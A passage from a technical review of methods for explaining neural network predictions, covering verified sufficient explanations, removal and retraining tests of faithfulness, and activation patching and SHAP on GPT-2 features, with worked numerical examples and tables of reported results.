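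An explanation is guaranteed to be sufficient as long as the verifier never "proves" something false. To guarantee that it is also minimal, the verifier must always reach an answer, because the algorithm keeps any input the verifier can't settle. When Wu and colleagues used a faster verifier without branch and bound, explaining each digit took 106 seconds, but the average explanation grew to 331 pixels. Many of the extra pixels may have been kept only because the bounds were loose.

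VeriX's explanations often include parts of the background. For an image of a "2", the explanation contained black pixels at the left and in the middle, where white pixels might have turned the digit into a "0" or a "3". Black pixels have the value zero, so they add nothing to the first-layer sums of the fully connected network that classified the digits. They can still belong to a sufficient explanation because changing them could change the predicted class.

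The result depends largely on the size of the range. For one image of a "0", shrinking the range to 1% made every pixel free, so the explanation was empty. This proves that changes that small cannot alter the classification, but it does not prove that the network ignored the image. For another network that classifies digits, Bassan and colleagues found that the average explanation grew from 59 pixels to 219 when they raised the permitted change from 0.007 to 0.012, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A claim that certain pixels are sufficient therefore means little if the range is not given.

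Wu and colleagues compared VeriX with Anchors, which looks for image segments that usually preserve the class when sampled content replaces the rest of the image. When they pasted 1,000 other images behind each Anchors explanation, only 37 of 100 digit explanations kept the class every time. They credit VeriX with 100%, but that figure measures something different, because VeriX's guarantee covers changes of at most 5%, not a whole new background.

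Bassan and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing every method's explanations against the same small changes. Only 25% of Anchors' explanations were sufficient for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For SIS, a similar method, the figures were 22%, 6% and 0%. A verifier searches for the worst possible combination of changes, which random sampling will usually miss, so even when an explanation fails this test, the prediction may stay the same under most ordinary changes. But the results show that a set of inputs should not be called sufficient without a proof, even if it passed many random trials.

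### Faster searches

Much of the work in 2025 and 2026 has gone into reducing the computation these proofs need. Bassan and colleagues first test each input on a smaller, abstract network. They build this network by merging units that behave alike within the range and adding an error margin large enough to cover any error from the merging. The abstract network outputs an interval that always contains the original network's output, so an explanation that is sufficient for the abstract network is also sufficient for the original.

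If the proof fails, the verifier produces a counterexample, and the algorithm runs it through the original network. If that network's predicted class changes, the input belongs in the explanation. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, so the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds another 10% at each step.

The method reduced the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 31 to 20 minutes for CIFAR-10, and from about six and a half hours to under three for traffic signs. The digit network had seven hidden layers of 200 units, and the others had two convolutional layers followed by dense layers. With a limit of 100 seconds, the method also produced smaller explanations for digits, averaging 204 pixels compared with 409 for the basic algorithm.

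The method took 36 seconds on a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image, compared with the almost two and a half hours earlier researchers had reported. However, its explanations were large, containing about 700 of the image's 1,458 pixels.

### Freeing many inputs at once

The basic algorithm is slow partly because it has to test the inputs in sequence. Testing each input separately and then freeing all those that pass could free too many. In "superb acting and superb acting", for example, either copy of the phrase can vary without changing the prediction while the other stays fixed, but varying both could change it.

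FAME, Boumazouza and colleagues' method, gets around this with linear bounds, which give a limit on how much each input could reduce the predicted class's lead over every rival. These limits can safely be added up. Suppose the bounds guarantee a lead of 10 over rival P and 20 over rival Q before any input changes, and three inputs could reduce these leads as follows:

| Input | Greatest loss against P | Greatest loss against Q |
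|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 8 |
| b | 7 | 4 |
| c | 3 | 3 |

Freeing all three could reduce the lead over P by 12 points, more than the lead of 10. FAME first frees c, which could remove at most 30% of any lead, and then a, which could remove at most 40%. Together they could reduce the lead over P by at most 5 points and the lead over the other class by at most 11. Both leads are larger than that, so the predicted class cannot change. Freeing b as well could eliminate the lead over P, so b stays fixed for now.

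The linear bounds are tighter when fewer inputs can vary together. FAME therefore limits how many more inputs may vary at once, frees the inputs it can, recalculates the bounds and repeats. Boumazouza and colleagues compared it with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX, on small networks. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers of ten units, and the convolutional ones had two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 20 units.

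| Network | VeriX+: pixels kept | VeriX+: seconds | FAME: pixels kept | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 14 | 225 | 9 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 57 | 122 | 6 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56 | 333 | 5 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185 | 322 | 7 |

FAME was faster every time, but its explanations were not always smaller, as the third row shows. They are also minimal only with respect to FAME's own bounds, so a stronger verifier might free more pixels. For the convolutional digit network, a final run of VeriX+ reduced the average explanation from 122 pixels to 114.

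The researchers also tried FAME on a small residual network for CIFAR-10 with five convolutional layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. One round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds freed 476 on average and took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. The paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, but with either figure, more than half of the image remained in the explanation.

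### When the verifier has no answer

In larger networks, verifiers often run out of time, and the basic algorithm then puts inputs with no answer into the explanation along with those that can really change the class. De Palma and colleagues separate the inputs into three groups:

- Invariant inputs can all vary together without changing the class.
- Counterfactual inputs can change the class, and the verifier has found an example.
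- Unknown inputs have no answer within the time limit.

The counterfactual and unknown inputs together form a sufficient explanation. When testing further inputs, the algorithm lets the unknown inputs vary along with the invariant ones, which makes counterexamples much easier to find. An input can therefore count as counterfactual because changing it together with unknown inputs changes the class, even if changing it with the invariant inputs alone could not.

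Their program, FaVeX, also saves time by reusing work. It starts with large batches of inputs, reuses the case splits from one proof as a starting point for the next, and looks for a new counterexample near the input that has come closest to being one. On fully connected networks, it was up to 16 times faster than a search that used only batches. The table gives its results for 784-pixel digit images and 1,024-pixel CIFAR-10 images.

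| Network and images | ReLU units | Permitted change | Pixels kept | Of these, counterfactual | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10, digits | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | – | 21 seconds |
| Two hidden layers of 50, digits | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | – | 48 seconds |
| Three layers, digits | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 160 | 10 minutes |
| Seven layers, digits | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 207 | 74 minutes |
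| Seven layers, CIFAR-10 | about 230,000 | 16/255 | 733 | 467 | 109 minutes |

With the older definition, the same program took over seven hours per CIFAR-10 image on the seven-layer network and found no counterexamples. These averages come from only three images. An explanation that keeps 733 of 1,024 pixels also gives a user very little information, even though it is provably sufficient. The division into groups is more informative because it shows which pixels can take part in changing the class.

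### Networks that keep their inputs apart

The problem is much easier if the network never combines its inputs before the final sum. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each input and adds up their outputs. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use this structure to find the smallest sufficient explanation, not just a minimal one.

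A verifier bounds how far each input's small network could shift the total towards the other class. The algorithm sorts the inputs by this worst-case shift and, starting with the smallest, lets as many as possible vary. Because the shifts add up, no other choice could let more inputs vary. A binary search finds where to stop, so the number of full-model verification calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

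| Data | Smallest explanation: inputs | Smallest explanation: seconds | Basic algorithm: inputs | Basic algorithm: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 4.0 | 36 | 16.3 | 637 |
| Credit | 3.8 | 133 | 3.8 | 408 |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 | 318 | 9.5 | 250 |

Additive models are considered easy to interpret because each small network's output can be plotted against its input, but a plot made from sampled points can miss a narrow dip between them. When the researchers replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, only 31% of the resulting explanations for the credit data and 25% of those for the loan data were actually sufficient.

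An additive model can't represent interactions between inputs, such as a heavy debt that matters only when income is low. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove that if even small groups of inputs can interact, finding the smallest explanation is as hard in the worst case as it is for an unrestricted network. The search remains manageable if the groups overlap very little or the explanation has to meet a stricter test.

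The stricter test gives each group its own copy of any free input it shares with another group. In the paper's example, two groups share a free input. If it is 0, the groups output −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they output 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the input can't change the class. But with separate copies, both groups could output −2 at once, and the explanation would fail the test. The stricter test lets a verifier bound each group separately, and every explanation that passes is sufficient, though it may contain more inputs than necessary.

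### Networks still out of reach

De Palma and colleagues' seven-layer network has about 17 million weights, far fewer than the billions in a large language model. Its designers also trained it to withstand small changes in a way that makes proofs easier, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably take longer to verify. De Palma and colleagues tested only feedforward networks with ReLU units, and expect that other architectures will need better verifiers. Bassan and colleagues also acknowledge that verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

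Transformers are particularly hard to verify because attention multiplies numbers that all vary with the input, which loosens the bounds just as PointNet's alignment matrices do. Text is also difficult because words are discrete, while most of these methods let each input vary over a continuous range. The text test in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* took under a second per sentence, but it varied the numbers in an embedding of the sentence. It could prove that small shifts in some of those numbers would not change the class, but this does not prove that a user could replace a particular word without changing the class.

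## Removing inputs and measuring the change

When a network is too large for a verifier, researchers usually use a black-box check instead. They remove the inputs that an explanation highlights, run the network again and measure how much its score changes. The result depends on how they alter the input and which response they count as evidence for the explanation.

### The common measures

*ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven text datasets for testing explanations, introduced two measures for explanations that pick out a set of words, R. Both use s, the model's probability for the class it originally predicted:

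```
comprehensiveness  =  s(x) - s(x without R)     higher is better
sufficiency        =  s(x) - s(R alone)         lower is better
```

Comprehensiveness is high if the prediction depended on R. Sufficiency is close to 0 if R was enough to support the prediction.

Infidelity is for explanations that give every input a number. In the formula, phi lists these numbers and I lists the amounts that the researchers subtract from the inputs. The product phi · I is the drop in score that the explanation predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual drop:

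```
infidelity  =  average over I of  ( phi · I  -  [ s(x) - s(x - I) ] )^2     lower is better
```

Deletion and insertion curves need only a ranking of the inputs. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the heatmap method of that name, proposed removing the pixels one after another in order of importance, or adding them in the same order, and measuring the area under the resulting curve:

```
deletion   =  average over k of  s(x without its k top-ranked inputs)     lower is better
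insertion  =  average over k of  s(the k top-ranked inputs alone)         higher is better
```

Researchers commonly delete pixels by turning them black, and insert them by restoring them to a blurred copy of the image.

These measures can diverge widely on the review "superb acting and superb acting". Suppose filter A stays at 0, so the positive score s is filter B's 2.4.

| Highlighted words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
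|---|---|---|
| The first "superb acting" | 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 | 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 |
| Both copies | 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 | 2.4 − 0 = 2.4 |
| "and" | 2.4 − 0 = 2.4 | 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 |

If an explanation highlights only one copy of repeated evidence, it gets a perfect score for sufficiency but zero for comprehensiveness, because removing that copy leaves another that produces the same output. An explanation that highlights only the word "and" also gets zero for comprehensiveness. Leave-one-out tests miss repeated evidence for the same reason.

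Infidelity depends on which removals go into the average. Suppose we treat each copy as a single input and remove one copy at a time. Scores of 0 for both copies predict the effects exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The Shapley values, 1.2 for each copy, predict drops that do not occur, so their infidelity is 1.44. If we also include the removal of both copies together, infidelity rises to 1.92 for the zeros and falls to 0.96 for the Shapley values.

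### Three measures with three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four inputs, each either on or off, which outputs 20 when all four are on. Turning off a single input lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. They compare three explanations, using the two inputs with the highest scores in each as the set R.

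| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 (best) | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 (best) | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 (best) |

The model behaves normally, in that turning an input on never lowers its score. The measures disagree because the inputs interact. Turning off input 1 lowers the score by 12 points, yet the score is only 1 when just inputs 1 and 2 are on. Turning off inputs 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19 points, although turning them off separately lowers it by only 2 and 1. If the effects added up, the explanation in the first row would rank first on all three measures.

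This does not contradict the proof by Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, that a single explanation can be optimal on ten measures at once. Their proof assumes that there are scores whose sums correctly rank the effects of all possible removals, and no such scores exist for the four-input model. Inputs 1 and 2 would need the highest scores to match the effects of single removals, but removing inputs 3 and 4 together lowers the output more than removing inputs 1 and 2 together.

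Shanklin and colleagues describe any measure of this kind by three choices:

- the comparisons, which are the altered inputs on which researchers run the model
- the assessment, which defines the response that counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation, which combines the results, for example as an average or a correlation.

Comprehensiveness and the average drop along a deletion curve differ only in the comparisons they make. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between measures arise because the measures test different claims, rather than because they test the same claim inaccurately. More precise measurement would not resolve these disagreements, so the choice of measure has to depend on what the explanation is for.

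They test this on the Wells Fargo procedure for credit refusals, which compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. Wells Fargo's illustration uses a strong reference applicant, at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why this applicant fell short. One example method in the official guidance also compares applicants with those who barely passed.

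Knowing the purpose of the notice is not enough to decide how to treat joint effects, such as the combined effect of a short credit history and heavy credit use. Dividing a joint effect between the factors avoids counting the same points twice, but reporting each factor's individual effect would help applicants find errors. The three-part description therefore helps identify which choices need a justification, though it cannot always provide one.

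### Inputs unlike the training data

Another problem with removal tests is that they can produce inputs unlike anything in most models' training data, such as a photograph with hundreds of black squares or a sentence with half its words missing. If the score falls, the removed inputs may have been important, or the model may be responding unpredictably to the unusual input.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar colours distort removal tests, using their hand-built colour counter, whose correct explanation they knew. In one version of the counter, unfamiliar colours don't affect the count. In the other, any pixel whose colour is neither a patch colour nor the background switches on extra units, which feed into the count through random connections. They ranked explanation methods by three removal tests and compared each ranking with the one based on the correct explanation. The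 table gives the rank correlations. Sensitivity-N checks whether the summed scores of a group of pixels match the effect of removing the group.

| Removal test | Unfamiliar colours have no effect | Unfamiliar colours disturb the count |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the disturbance, the insertion ranking had almost no relation to the known-answer ranking. Zhang and colleagues chose how strongly the extra units disturb the count, so these figures don't measure how large the problem is in a trained network. The left-hand column may be more worrying, because insertion agreed only moderately with the known-answer ranking even when unfamiliar colours were harmless. Part of that disagreement may come from the known-answer ranking itself, which used F1 scores and so penalized blurred heatmaps.

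A less conspicuous replacement may reduce the problem. *H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD, which estimates each removed pixel from the surrounding ones and adds a little noise. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) replaces pixels with the average colour of the dataset. One reason is that Integrated Gradients commonly uses black as its reference, so replacing pixels with black would build the same arbitrary choice into both the test and the explanation.

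Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. They argue that scores computed relative to black describe the difference between a pixel and a black one, so replacing pixels with another colour doesn't test what the scores measure. Both positions are reasonable, for different purposes. The replacement should match the reference when checking whether a method's scores are correct relative to that reference, but it is fairer to try several replacements when comparing methods that use different references.

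### Retraining after removal

Another remedy is to retrain on the altered inputs. Hooker and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2019 called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels from every image in a dataset, train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy is evidence for the explanation. By this test, many popular explanation methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

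That result is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because ROAR tests a new model. If every review contains "superb acting" twice and an explanation correctly highlights one copy, the new model can learn from the other after the highlighted one is removed and stay just as accurate. The outline of the removed region can also reveal the class, the same kind of leak that let a predictor identify digits from a single selected pixel.

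Cai and colleagues found another leak, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes pixels in order from the most positive score, so pixels with negative scores stay in the image, and these can still be informative. Suppose a patch of a kite adds 1 point to the class score for "kite" but 3 points to the score of every other class. The patch lowers the softmax probability of "kite", so an accurate explanation of that probability gives it a negative score, even though it shows part of the kite. Once the more positive pixels are gone, a retrained model can learn to recognize kites from patches like this.

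They therefore suggest keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them. To save time and stay closer to the original model, they also freeze its earlier layers and retrain only the classification head. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. They run the test twice, once keeping the most relevant pixels and once removing them, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves, where a larger area is better.

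On three small image datasets, Integrated Gradients scored 72, 20 and 22, while the plain gradient scored 26, −1 and 0. With ROAR, both had done worse than random removal. Cai and colleagues regard the new ranking as a success because theory predicts that Integrated Gradients will do better. This reasoning is circular, and the test also favours Integrated Gradients because it replaces pixels with that method's own reference. When Integrated Gradients scored only 3 on a transformer for photographs, compared with 21.5 on a ResNet, Cai and colleagues blamed the method rather than the test. They may be right both times, but only a test on a network whose important inputs are already known could confirm it.

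### Fine-tuning on masked inputs

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid retraining a model for each explanation method:

1. Make a copy of the model and continue its training on inputs with random parts masked, up to a fixed share of the input.
2. Take the inputs that the explanation highlights, and mask a random selection of them.
3. Never mask more than the share used in the first step.
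4. Measure how much more often the copy now gives the wrong class.

Because the training masks are random, they contain no information about the class, and the same copy can be used to test every explanation method. The limit in the third step keeps the amount of masking within the range used in the copy's training.

To check the procedure, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from established methods and mixed in random noise, in amounts from 0% to 100%. A good test should rank the noisier versions lower. The table shows how well each test ranked the explanations for a ResNet when the test removed the highlighted pixels. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 a completely reversed one. R-Fidelity removes a random part of the highlighted pixels but uses the original model.

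| Images and explanation method | Ordinary removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad (squared) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad (squared) | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, ordinary removal and ROAR ranked the noisiest heatmaps as the most faithful, or nearly the most. Only F-Fidelity got the order mostly right. On sentiment classification with a recurrent network, however, even ordinary removal ranked the versions correctly.

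When the researchers kept the highlighted pixels and removed the others, all four tests ranked the image explanations correctly. This result supports Cai and colleagues' preference for keeping the highlighted pixels rather than removing them, and it doesn't rely on a theory about which method should perform best.

But telling a heatmap from a noisier version of itself is easy, so success at it doesn't show that F-Fidelity can choose between two plausible methods that highlight different objects. The fine-tuned copy may also rely on different inputs from the original model, since random masking encourages it to use evidence it could otherwise have ignored. A researcher could check for this by comparing how the two models respond to small changes familiar to both.

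### Language models trained with masking

A model trained on masked inputs from the start can be tested without making a modified copy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes one such model, Steerling-8B, which learned to write by filling in masked words. Its training replaced anywhere from none to all of the words in a text with a special mask token, so masking a word during a test gives the model a kind of input it was trained on.

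The paper's definition of faithfulness, which requires an explanation to predict the effects of familiar changes, has two conditions, agreement and validity. In the first, xi is the tolerance:

```
agreement:   | observed change in output  -  change predicted from the scores |  <=  xi
validity:    the changes belong to a family that the model's training covered
```

The definition separates two faults that can be hard to tell apart when a removal test gives a poor result. The explanation may predict the wrong effect (a failure of agreement), or the effect may reveal little about the model's ordinary behaviour (a failure of validity). Blacking out pixels usually fails on validity, while gradients often fail on agreement when the changes are large.

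Scores can agree with the observed changes trivially, though. Steerling-8B scores a word by the change in output when a mask replaces it, so its scores for single words match the observed changes by definition. They may not predict the change when several words are removed together, such as both copies of a repeated phrase.

A model trained to fill gaps can often predict a masked word from its neighbours, so masking a word may change the output only slightly even if the model used that word when it was present.

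Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. A model trained on masked text can therefore still be capable, but most existing language models were not trained this way. Fine-tuning them on masked text would help, though according to the paper the guarantees would probably be weaker.

### Explanation methods trained to score well

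Researchers can train an explanation method to maximize a faithfulness score. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do this in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* with Ra-NEM, which adds a second network that ranks the pixels of an image. During training, they pick a random number k, keep the k top-ranked pixels and replace the others with black, a blur or noise. They then adjust the second network to raise the probability of the original class.

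Ra-NEM was tested on four image models. Each method's score was the area under its insertion curve minus the area under its deletion curve, so higher is better. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It ranked first on three of the models but fifth on VGG16, where RISE ranked first.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) also trains a network to rank image regions, and reports the best overall results on a vision transformer. Guo and colleagues' method, DeepFaith, learns from existing explanations that score well on ten measures. It had or tied for the best average rank on all 12 of their tasks. On photographs, that average was between 3.3 and 4.4 out of 15 methods, so other methods still beat it on some measures.

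When such a method scores high, it has found an effective order for removing or adding inputs. This gives information about the model, but the order may not match what the model used. On "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", the rule-based film-review model returns 0.9 because of "very good" and never uses "nice". The table shows three rankings of the words, with averages over the three steps.

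| Ranking | Scores as words are removed | Deletion | Scores as words are added | Insertion | Insertion − deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, nice, very | 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.23 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| good, very, nice | 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 0.47 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| nice, good, very | 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

Of the six possible rankings, the first has the best deletion and combined scores. A perfectly trained method would therefore rank "nice", which the model did not use, above "very", which it did. The ranking that puts both used words first scores best only on insertion.

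Any single ranking relies on the assumption that the best set of k inputs always lies within the best set of k + 1. The sentence also breaks this assumption, because the best single word to keep is "nice", but the best pair is "very" and "good". Møller and colleagues concede that the assumption is arguably unrealistic for many models, and point out that every method that produces a single heatmap relies on it.

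A method's score on a measure it was trained on is not independent evidence, so Møller and colleagues also report other checks. When they randomized the model's weights, Ra-NEM's rankings changed almost completely, which shows that the rankings depend on the model. Changing a ResNet's predicted class required blacking out only 17% of the pixels with Ra-NEM, compared with 24% with RISE. But this is another removal test, and Ra-NEM had also been trained with blacked-out pixels. The VGG16 with blocked rows, where some pixels provably have no effect, would be a more independent check.

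### What to record for a removal test

A report of a removal test should state what replaced the inputs and whether the explanation used the same value as its reference. Møller and colleagues tried three replacements on one image model. Ra-NEM's score fell from 0.47 with black pixels to 0.26 with a blur, but it still beat RISE and Integrated Gradients with all three replacements. For text, the choice between masking and deleting words also matters because the remaining words may have different neighbours.

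A report of a removal test should name the score that the researchers measured. If a class leads its only rival by 10 points before the softmax, removing an input that contributes 2 points to that lead lowers the class's probability only from 99.995% to 99.97%. The change looks large in the class scores and negligible in the probability, and it doesn't show up at all if the researchers record only whether the predicted class changed.

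The number of inputs removed together also affects the result. Researchers can test several amounts, as *ERASER* does by averaging over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. The units removed should suit the explanation. *NObSP* (2026) removes whole regions when it tests coarse heatmaps, because their scores do not distinguish individual pixels. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for how much information is removed under each method's scores, since a method may otherwise do better or worse only because it removes more.

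Finally, the researchers should repeat the test with randomly chosen inputs, using the same number of inputs in groups of the same size and shape. The shape matters because Muzellec and colleagues found that at least one removal measure favours scattered dots over smooth blobs. In Cai and colleagues' ROAR experiment, Integrated Gradients ranked first among the three explanation methods on one dataset but did worse than random removal, which the ranking alone would not have shown.

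## Intervening on the internals of language models

A removal test can show that the output changed, but not how the removal changed it. Researchers who have a model's weights can also overwrite the values it computes as it runs. This can show whether information from a highlighted word reached the output, and which parts of the network carried it. It is the main white-box check left for large language models, because verifiers can't yet handle them and their attention layers connect every word to the output.

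### What attention can exclude

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. An attention head updates these lists. For position i, it gives every visible position j a match score, z_ij, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds a weighted sum of values from those positions:

```
weight_ij  =  exp(z_ij) / ( sum over visible positions k of exp(z_ik) )
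new_i      =  old_i  +  sum over visible positions j of  weight_ij * value_j
```

Softmax attention gives every visible token some weight, apart from rounding, because the exponential function is always positive. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that the weights must spread out as the number of tokens grows. A small weight doesn't guarantee a small effect, since the value it multiplies may be large. Every token also reduces the weights of the others by adding to the softmax denominator.

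We can therefore rule out with certainty only the tokens that the model cannot access. Most models that generate text work from left to right, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. If an explanation of the tenth word of a reply highlights the twelfth, it is certainly wrong. But the whole question comes before the reply, so this rule doesn't exclude any word in the question.

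Some researchers have replaced the softmax with a function that can give a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, did so to improve performance on long texts. One version subtracts a threshold from every match score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights add up to 1. For three hypothetical match scores, the threshold is 1.4:

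| Word | Match score | Softmax weight | Sparse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2.0 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| acting | 1.8 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| but | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0 |

The sparse weights stay the same as long as the score for "but" does not exceed 1.4, just as a window in a max-pooling layer has no effect while its value stays below the maximum. However, this rules out "but" only for one head at one position. If each position draws on five others in every layer, four layers allow 625 routes to the output, so a trace through a deep model may still rule out very little.

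### Copying an activation from one run to another

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. To test a highlighted word, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in that word. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", each followed by the same list of possible answers.
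2. Run the model on both inputs, store the activations and record the score for the answer "Italy".
3. Run the model on the "Paris" input again, but overwrite one activation with its value from the "Rome" run.
4. Let the later layers recompute, and measure how far the score for "Italy" rises.
5. Repeat this for other positions, layers and components.

Any difference between the first two runs must come from the changed word, because everything else is the same. If copying an activation restores "Italy", that activation can carry information from the word to the output. If an activation has the same value in both runs, nothing about the change passed through it. In a left-to-right model, all activations at positions before the changed word must be the same in both runs, so checking them is a useful test of the software.

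Repeating the procedure at each layer shows how information travels from "Rome" to the output. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the position of "Rome", so copying that position fully restores the answer. In the last layer, only the final position can affect the next word. In between, the researcher can see where copying the "Rome" position stops restoring the answer and copying a later position starts to restore it.

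Suppose two attention heads carry information about the city to the final position, and the score for "Italy" is the sum of their outputs, capped at 3.

| Run | Head A | Head B | Score for "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| "Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris", with A copied from "Rome" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "Paris", with B copied from "Rome" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| "Rome", with A copied from "Paris" | 0 | 2 | 2 |
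| "Rome", with B copied from "Paris" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "Rome", with both copied from "Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Copying A into the "Paris" run raises the score by 3, but overwriting A in the "Rome" run lowers it by only 1. Copying B alone raises the score by 2, but overwriting B doesn't change it. A researcher who only tested overwriting would wrongly conclude that B can't affect the score.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two directions measure different quantities. Let Y(r, m) be the output when the component has its value from run m and the rest of the input comes from run r:

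```
effect of restoring    =  Y(Paris, Rome)  - Y(Paris, Paris)
effect of overwriting  =  Y(Rome, Rome)   - Y(Rome, Paris)
interaction            =  effect of overwriting - effect of restoring
```

For head A, the interaction is 1 − 3 = −2. It would be zero if the later layers just added up the contributions, and it tends to be small when the two inputs are very similar. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million weights, the two directions ranked the attention heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) when the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. With less similar inputs, the correlation fell to about 0.51 on two other tasks, and to as low as 0.10 on larger versions of GPT-2.

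Very similar inputs make the result more reliable but narrow the claim it can support. The pair "Rome" and "Paris" tests information that distinguishes these two cities. It cannot show how the model used what both inputs share, which includes the words "capital of" and the fact that each names a city. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes the altered prompt as essentially defining the task. A word can therefore pass a patching test with one replacement and fail it with another.

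### SHAP scores and steering

Explanation methods can score a model's internal features instead of its input words. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents an activation as a long list of features, most of which are zero on any particular text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP scores for such features predict the effects of changing them. They used 32,768 features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and scored the features by their effect on the predictions. They then steered GPT-2 by raising one feature at a time at the last token, and measured the shift in its preference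 for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlations between scores and effects for the 116 features that were active often enough to test.

| Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| SHAP, small network | 0.28 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Integrated Gradients, small network | 0.28 | −0.05 (not significant) |
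| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.41 |

SHAP weakly indicated which features had large effects, but did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". On the small network, SHAP and the two gradient methods agreed with each other much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between explanation methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right about the model.

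The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems. Each score is an average over 2,000 sentences. For the linear classifier, it equals the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's average on those sentences and its average on 100 reference sentences. Both sets came from a random split of the same data, so the two averages differ mostly by chance, and chance largely determines the score's sign. This would explain why the plain weights predicted the direction and the SHAP scores did not. When Xie and Al-Moubayed scored single sentences instead, the correlation with the direction was positive, but only 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the small network among active features. The remaining mismatch may be partly because SHAP explained the added classifiers, which can use information that GPT-2 doesn't use to choose its next word.

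They also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. A changed feature outscored a randomly chosen one 79% of the time when they added a clause expressing sentiment, but only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, when they deleted a sentiment word. A method that scores the features present in a sentence may thus miss the effect of something absent.

### Checking a model's account of itself

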